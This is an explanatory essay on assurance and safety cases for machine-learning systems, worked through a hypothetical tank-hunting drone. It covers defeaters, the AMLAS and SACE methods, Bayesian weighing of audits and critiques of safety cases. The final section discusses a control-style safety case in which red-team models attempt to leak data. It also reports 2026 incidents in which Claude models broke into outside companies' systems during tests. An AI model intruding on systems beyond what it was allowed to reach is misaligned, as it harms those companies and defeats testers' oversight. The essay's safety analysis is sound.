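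In an American case, a trader named Coscia had used software to manipulate a market by placing false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that would do this. If he had only told a learning system to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders, his intent would have been much harder to prove.

Sometimes test records can establish responsibility without an explanation of the network. If the drone's instructions say that nobody has tested it over mud and a commander sends it across a muddy valley full of buses, the commander has knowingly taken a risk, even if nobody learns that the network relied on snow. Salmanowitz similarly suggests tracing responsibility to whoever reviewed the system's behaviour in simulation and then decided to delegate the task to it. The manufacturer's responsibility is more likely to depend on the cause, because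 investigators would need to know whether its engineers had seen signs of the fault.

The two purposes also need different evidence. To predict failures, an army needs claims about many future runs, whereas investigators need the cause of one strike. If they find that the network attacked the bus because of the snow, the army can ground the other drones that use the network until engineers fix it, which may prevent a similar strike.

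## How an assurance case combines tests, proofs and explanations

An army may have test flights, a braking proof and heat maps for the same drone and still not know whether together they justify using it. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use and setting. Engineers usually call it a safety case if the argument is about safety.

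Under many older safety standards, engineers rate how dangerous a failure would be, then apply the measures listed for that rating. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this hardly works for machine learning. A safety function with the strictest rating should fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks typically get between one case in 10 and one in 1,000 wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. Adler and Klaes therefore want developers to argue, for each system, that the measures they chose are enough.

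### Claims, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the drone stays inside the commander's boundary". Evidence is a record of something people observed or calculated, such as a test report or a proof. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or smaller claims, support a larger claim. The context is what the claim applies to, including the drone's version and operating conditions.

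A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, piece of evidence or inference. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives an example involving a small drone. The claim is that its battery has enough charge to complete the mission, and the defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

The most widely used notation, the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), represents an assurance case as a tree. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes its symbols. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and circles hold evidence. A hollow diamond under a claim means that its support is incomplete.

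An extension of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) also shows defeaters. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater doesn't dispute the evidence, but gives a reason to think it doesn't support the claim.

### A case for the tank drone

Suppose the army wants to claim that the drone fails on no more than one run in 100 when hunting tanks on open ground in daylight. A short assurance case might divide this claim into six sub-claims.

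| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One failed run in 100 is acceptable for these missions | Judgement of commanders and lawyers | Some missions may be close to civilians |
| The network recognises tanks on open ground | 300 flawless runs over snow | The network may rely on snow |
| The drone stays inside the commander's boundary | Braking proof and tests of the brakes | A tailwind may lengthen the stopping distance |
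| The drone never attacks after an abort | Proof about the attack software and trials of the radio link | The enemy may jam the radio |
| The drone holds fire over unfamiliar ground | A detector that stops 80 percent of runs over mud | It misses the other 20 percent |
| Crews keep to the limits on use | Training records and exercises | Crews may ignore limits in battle |

The snow problem is an undercutting defeater, because all 300 runs succeeded but do not support a claim about open ground in general. If testers flew the drone over mud and it failed seven times out of ten, those failures would be a rebutting defeater.

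The army can respond by narrowing the claim to snow-covered ground. The 300 runs support that claim with 95 percent confidence for the kinds of light, target and camouflage on the test ranges. The narrower claim is less useful, and the army has to state the limit to snow in its instructions for crews.

Otherwise, the army has to test over mud. Another 299 flawless runs there would support the same 1 percent limit, but fewer are enough if mud is rare. For example, if the army expects only one run in ten to be over mud and would accept an overall failure rate of 2 percent, it needs 26 flawless runs. These put an upper bound of about 11 percent on the failure rate over mud, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 is 0.02. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the army can claim the 2 percent limit with only 90 percent confidence. It would also need separate test flights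 over sand and grass.

### Where York's methods admit explanations

The University of York publishes two detailed methods for building assurance cases. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, such as the drone's network, and SACE covers the whole autonomous system.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has a pattern in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for developers to fill in. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a component that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake, counts 34 items of evidence that the AMLAS process produces.

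Checks at the data stage might have caught the drone's snow problem before anyone trained the network. Developers have to list how conditions vary and check that their data covers the variation. In one example, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. The developers look for combinations with no pictures and explain why any gaps are acceptable. A similar check on the drone's photographs would have shown that none included mud, provided that somebody had put the kind of ground on the list. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6 percent of the training data came from men.

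Under AMLAS, developers must set performance and robustness requirements for every component, but they may add one for interpretability only if they link it clearly to safety. Experts can then judge the component's explanations. For instance, an eye-disease system from DeepMind maps the retina before making its diagnosis, and testers could show clinicians the map alone to find out whether they can interpret it. This would test how readable the map is, but not how often the diagnosis is right.

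The verification pattern in AMLAS has branches for tests and formal proofs, and developers can add other methods if they justify them. A study of the drone's heat maps could be one of these other methods.

SACE starts from a broader claim, that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), splits this into one claim about the system inside its operating conditions and another about it outside them. To support the second, developers must show that the system recognises when it is leaving those conditions, stays safe during the change, and then follows a strategy to minimise risk. Even if the drone's operating conditions exclude mud, its assurance case would therefore have to show what the drone does when the snow melts. A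 detector that misses 20 percent of muddy runs would be weak support.

The verification pattern in SACE has branches for testing and formal proof but none for explanations. Under this method, an explanation would be most useful for justifying other parts of the case, such as the list of conditions that testers need to cover.

### A hospital case that uses explanations

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), also from York, shows how explanations can serve as evidence. Its example is a system that advises clinicians on when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator. The safety argument for this system, drawn in GSN, uses three kinds of explanation.

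Influential instances are the training examples that most affected a prediction. Counterfactuals are small changes to a patient's data that would reverse the model's advice. If a trivial change would reverse it, that is a sign that the model isn't robust. Feature importance scores let clinicians check whether the model relies on medically sensible measurements.

For the drone, the influential instances would all be winter photographs, and a counterfactual might show that darkening the snow stops the network from detecting a tank. Engineers could use either result to decide what to test next.

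The hospital example is weak evidence of reliability. It demonstrates robustness for only one patient, and by the formula for test flights, one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. The paper was meant to show where explanations fit in a safety argument, and it acknowledges that they are not sufficient by themselves. Developers also have to produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

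This use of explanations is still uncommon. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) describes their formal use in safety assurance in Britain's National Health Service as "limited and largely conceptual", and proposes making them a routine part of it. An earlier survey, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), warned that explanations cannot guarantee that a model meets its other requirements.

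### Weighing a piece of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want stricter reasoning in assurance cases, with sub-claims that guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. Success over snow, mud, sand and grass guarantees success on open ground only if these four cover every difference in the ground that affects the network. The army has to add this as a further claim, which then needs evidence and is much easier to challenge once it is written down.

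They also ask whether a piece of evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. Write *e* for the evidence, *c* for the claim and ¬*c* for its opposite. One measure of the evidence's weight is:

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)]

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The weight is 1 if the evidence could appear only when the claim is true, and 0 if it is equally likely either way.

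The weight of the same 300 runs depends on the claim they are used to support. For the claim that the drone fails on fewer than one run in 100 over snow, their weight is about 0.88, because a drone that fails once in 1,000 runs would complete all 300 runs without failing 74 percent of the time, while one that fails once in 100 would do so about 5 percent of the time. For the claim that the network does not rely on snow, their weight is 0, because a flawless record over snow is equally likely whether or not the network relies on it.

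The wording of the evidence matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby note that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if failures along the way are ignored. The test report should therefore state that the drone flew 300 consecutive runs without failure and that there were no failures outside those runs.

Assurance 2.0 has no special category for explanations. Engineers can use an explanation anywhere in an assurance case, but like any other evidence, it has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. To judge whether it does, they need to know how often the explanation is wrong.

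### How much a clean audit is worth

Suppose engineers think, before any flights over mud, there is a 20 percent chance the drone's network relies on a spurious cue. An outside team audits the network with heat maps and other explanations and does not flag it. In earlier trials, the team flagged 60 percent of networks that relied on a spurious cue and 10 percent of sound ones.

Of 1,000 such networks, 200 would rely on a cue, and the audit would miss 80 of them. It would also pass 720 of the 800 sound ones. So 80 of the 800 networks that passed would rely on a cue. The clean audit therefore lowers the chance that this network relies on one from 20 to 10 percent. If the team had flagged the network, the chance would have risen to 60 percent.

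This calculation depends on accurate error rates for the audit, which somebody has to measure by planting cues in some networks and leaving others sound. Small trials give imprecise estimates. If the team had examined 20 networks of each kind and flagged 12 with cues and 2 without, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 36 to 81 percent for the detection rate and 1 to 32 percent for the false-alarm rate. Across those ranges, a clean audit could leave the chance of a cue anywhere between about 5 and 19 percent. At the upper end, the audit would barely have lowered that chance. Real cues may also be harder to find than planted ones.

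A second clean audit would lower the chance from 10 to about 5 percent if its errors were independent of the first audit's, but they may not be. If both teams compute Shapley values using only snowy background pictures, both will assign the snow a value of zero, and the second audit adds no evidence.

To turn the 10 percent into a failure rate, engineers need to know how often the drone fails over mud if its network relies on the cue, and how often if it doesn't. The audit provides neither rate. If those rates were 90 percent and 1 percent, the engineers' best estimate would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10 percent. That average is also misleading, because all the drones share one network. The army faces a one in ten chance that nearly every muddy run will fail, which is much worse than losing one run in ten.

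A clean audit does not by itself justify less testing. Under the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who starts with 90 percent confidence that the drone meets its design goal, a failure rate of one in 10,000, needs only 76 flawless runs instead of about 300. But the audit gives 90 percent confidence only that one cause of failure, reliance on spurious cues, is absent, and a network that doesn't rely on them could still be bad at recognising tanks.

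Explanations can be less accurate if engineers use them only to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim in the assurance case. A false alarm then wastes a few test flights, whereas relying on an audit that missed a fault could put a faulty drone into service.

### Bias, paperwork and invented numbers

The best-known objection to safety cases comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who argued in 2011 that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, so engineers should try to show that it is *unsafe*. The drone's makers could easily make this mistake by flying another 300 runs over snow.

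Bloomfield and Rushby accept that bias is a natural concern. They propose searching for defeaters throughout development and recording how engineers dealt with each. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. In principle this answers much of Leveson's objection, but the result depends on whether the second team has the time and authority to challenge the first team's case. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training engineers and managers in these ideas, which is slight evidence that the ideas reduce bias.

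In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the case had missed the danger and that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

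An army could treat the drone's 300 flawless runs in the same way, as a reason not to examine anything else closely. Haddon-Cave's inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases". Long cases are hard to check. According to Yu and colleagues, the case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers of large cases may end up checking the presentation instead of the argument.

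Numbers can also be falsely reassuring. If the drone's top claim needs all six sub-claims, and the army has 95 percent confidence in each, its confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent, assuming the six are independent. But for most of them, the 95 percent would be a guess. For example, no count of trials supports the claim that crews will respect the limits in battle. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. They slightly changed the examples the inventors had used and showed that every method could give implausible results.

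In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to rate the weight of evidence in terms such as "low" or "high", and to use numbers for trying out different assumptions. That seems sensible for the drone. The army can calculate a failure rate over snow because testers counted runs, and it can calculate how much evidence an audit provides if someone has measured its errors. Multiplying these figures by a guess about crews would produce a number that looked much better supported than it was.

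### One case for lawyers, officials and testers

One assurance case could serve all three checks that an American version of the drone must pass. Lawyers would look mainly at the operating conditions and how often the drone attacks civilian vehicles. Policy officials would also need the claims about boundaries, aborts and training. Testers could use the list of open defeaters to plan their next flights.

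The main benefit is that everyone would work from the same description of the weapon. Lawyers deciding whether to approve the drone for "open ground" would see the open defeater beside the sub-claim about recognising tanks. But a mistake in a shared case could mislead all the reviewers at once, so each group still needs people willing to challenge it.

An assurance case of this kind cannot make legal decisions. Hawkins and colleagues exclude legal and ethical questions from SACE, which takes the definition of acceptable risk as given.

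### What to redo after a change

Diemert and Weber (2022) write in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that engineers have traditionally treated a safety case as a fixed document, finished before a system enters service. They give the example of a delivery robot that has to detect the edge of the pavement. If the city paints some edges bright red, the robot may no longer recognise them and could drive into traffic. The repainting invalidates the safety case even though the robot has not changed.

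For the drone, the evidence that the army has to replace depends on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the network | Recognition tests, heat maps, audits, robustness proofs and the detector's miss rate | Braking proof, abort proof and radio trials |
| The army moves the drone to a new front | Tests and detector measurements in the new conditions | Results for conditions that both fronts share |
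| The enemy invents a new decoy | Tests against the decoy | Braking proof and abort proof |

After retraining, the old recognition tests can still provide some evidence if the assessor has good grounds to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. The audit team's measured error rates may still apply if the new network has a similar design, but the team has to audit the new network itself.

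Updating an assurance case is easier if engineers can trace each claim to the parts of the system it depends on. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes developing a system around an assurance case that changes with it, and applies the method to an underwater vehicle whose safety controller has formal proofs. With such links, the drone's engineers could find which claims to reopen after retraining. Someone would still have to watch for changes outside the system, such as a new enemy decoy. Bloomfield and colleagues, who studied autonomous road vehicles, therefore want every case to address whether the system will stay trustworthy as its environment and the threats to it change.

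### AI as reviewer and as subject

AI could reduce the work of keeping such cases up to date. Gohar and Lutz asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to find defeaters in two existing cases, one for equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for the small drone's battery. The model fully identified more than half of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had already listed, partly identified more than a third, and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the battery, including that the drone might use extra power avoiding birds.

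The model had trouble with defeaters that cast doubt on an unstated assumption. In the collider's case, a safety system watches for the loss of a certain radio-frequency signal. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to watch, but this question was missing from the model's output. The drone's dependence on snow raises the same kind of doubt, about whether the network recognises tanks by the right feature.

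Yu and colleagues had four newer models review whole cases. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes made things up or gave advice too general to be useful. The researchers concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. Current models are far more capable than these, so the results probably understate what AI reviewers can do now. A harder problem is that AI also makes it easy to write a 500-page case. If one model writes the case and a similar model reviews it, both may overlook the same assumption, and the army could end up with a long but flawed case like the Nimrod's.

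Researchers have also begun to sketch safety cases for frontier models. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues outlined one to show that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company would not leak sensitive data. The main evidence would come from a team that builds models to try to leak data in a test environment that imitates the agent's real one, so that the company can measure how well its safeguards work. This argument does not require an explanation of why the agent acts as it does, but it does require evidence that the team tried hard enough and that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.

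An assurance case might also have helped prevent the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. If the testers had listed "the exercises have no internet access" as a claim, it would have needed evidence, and trying to open an outside web page from the test machines could have shown it was false.
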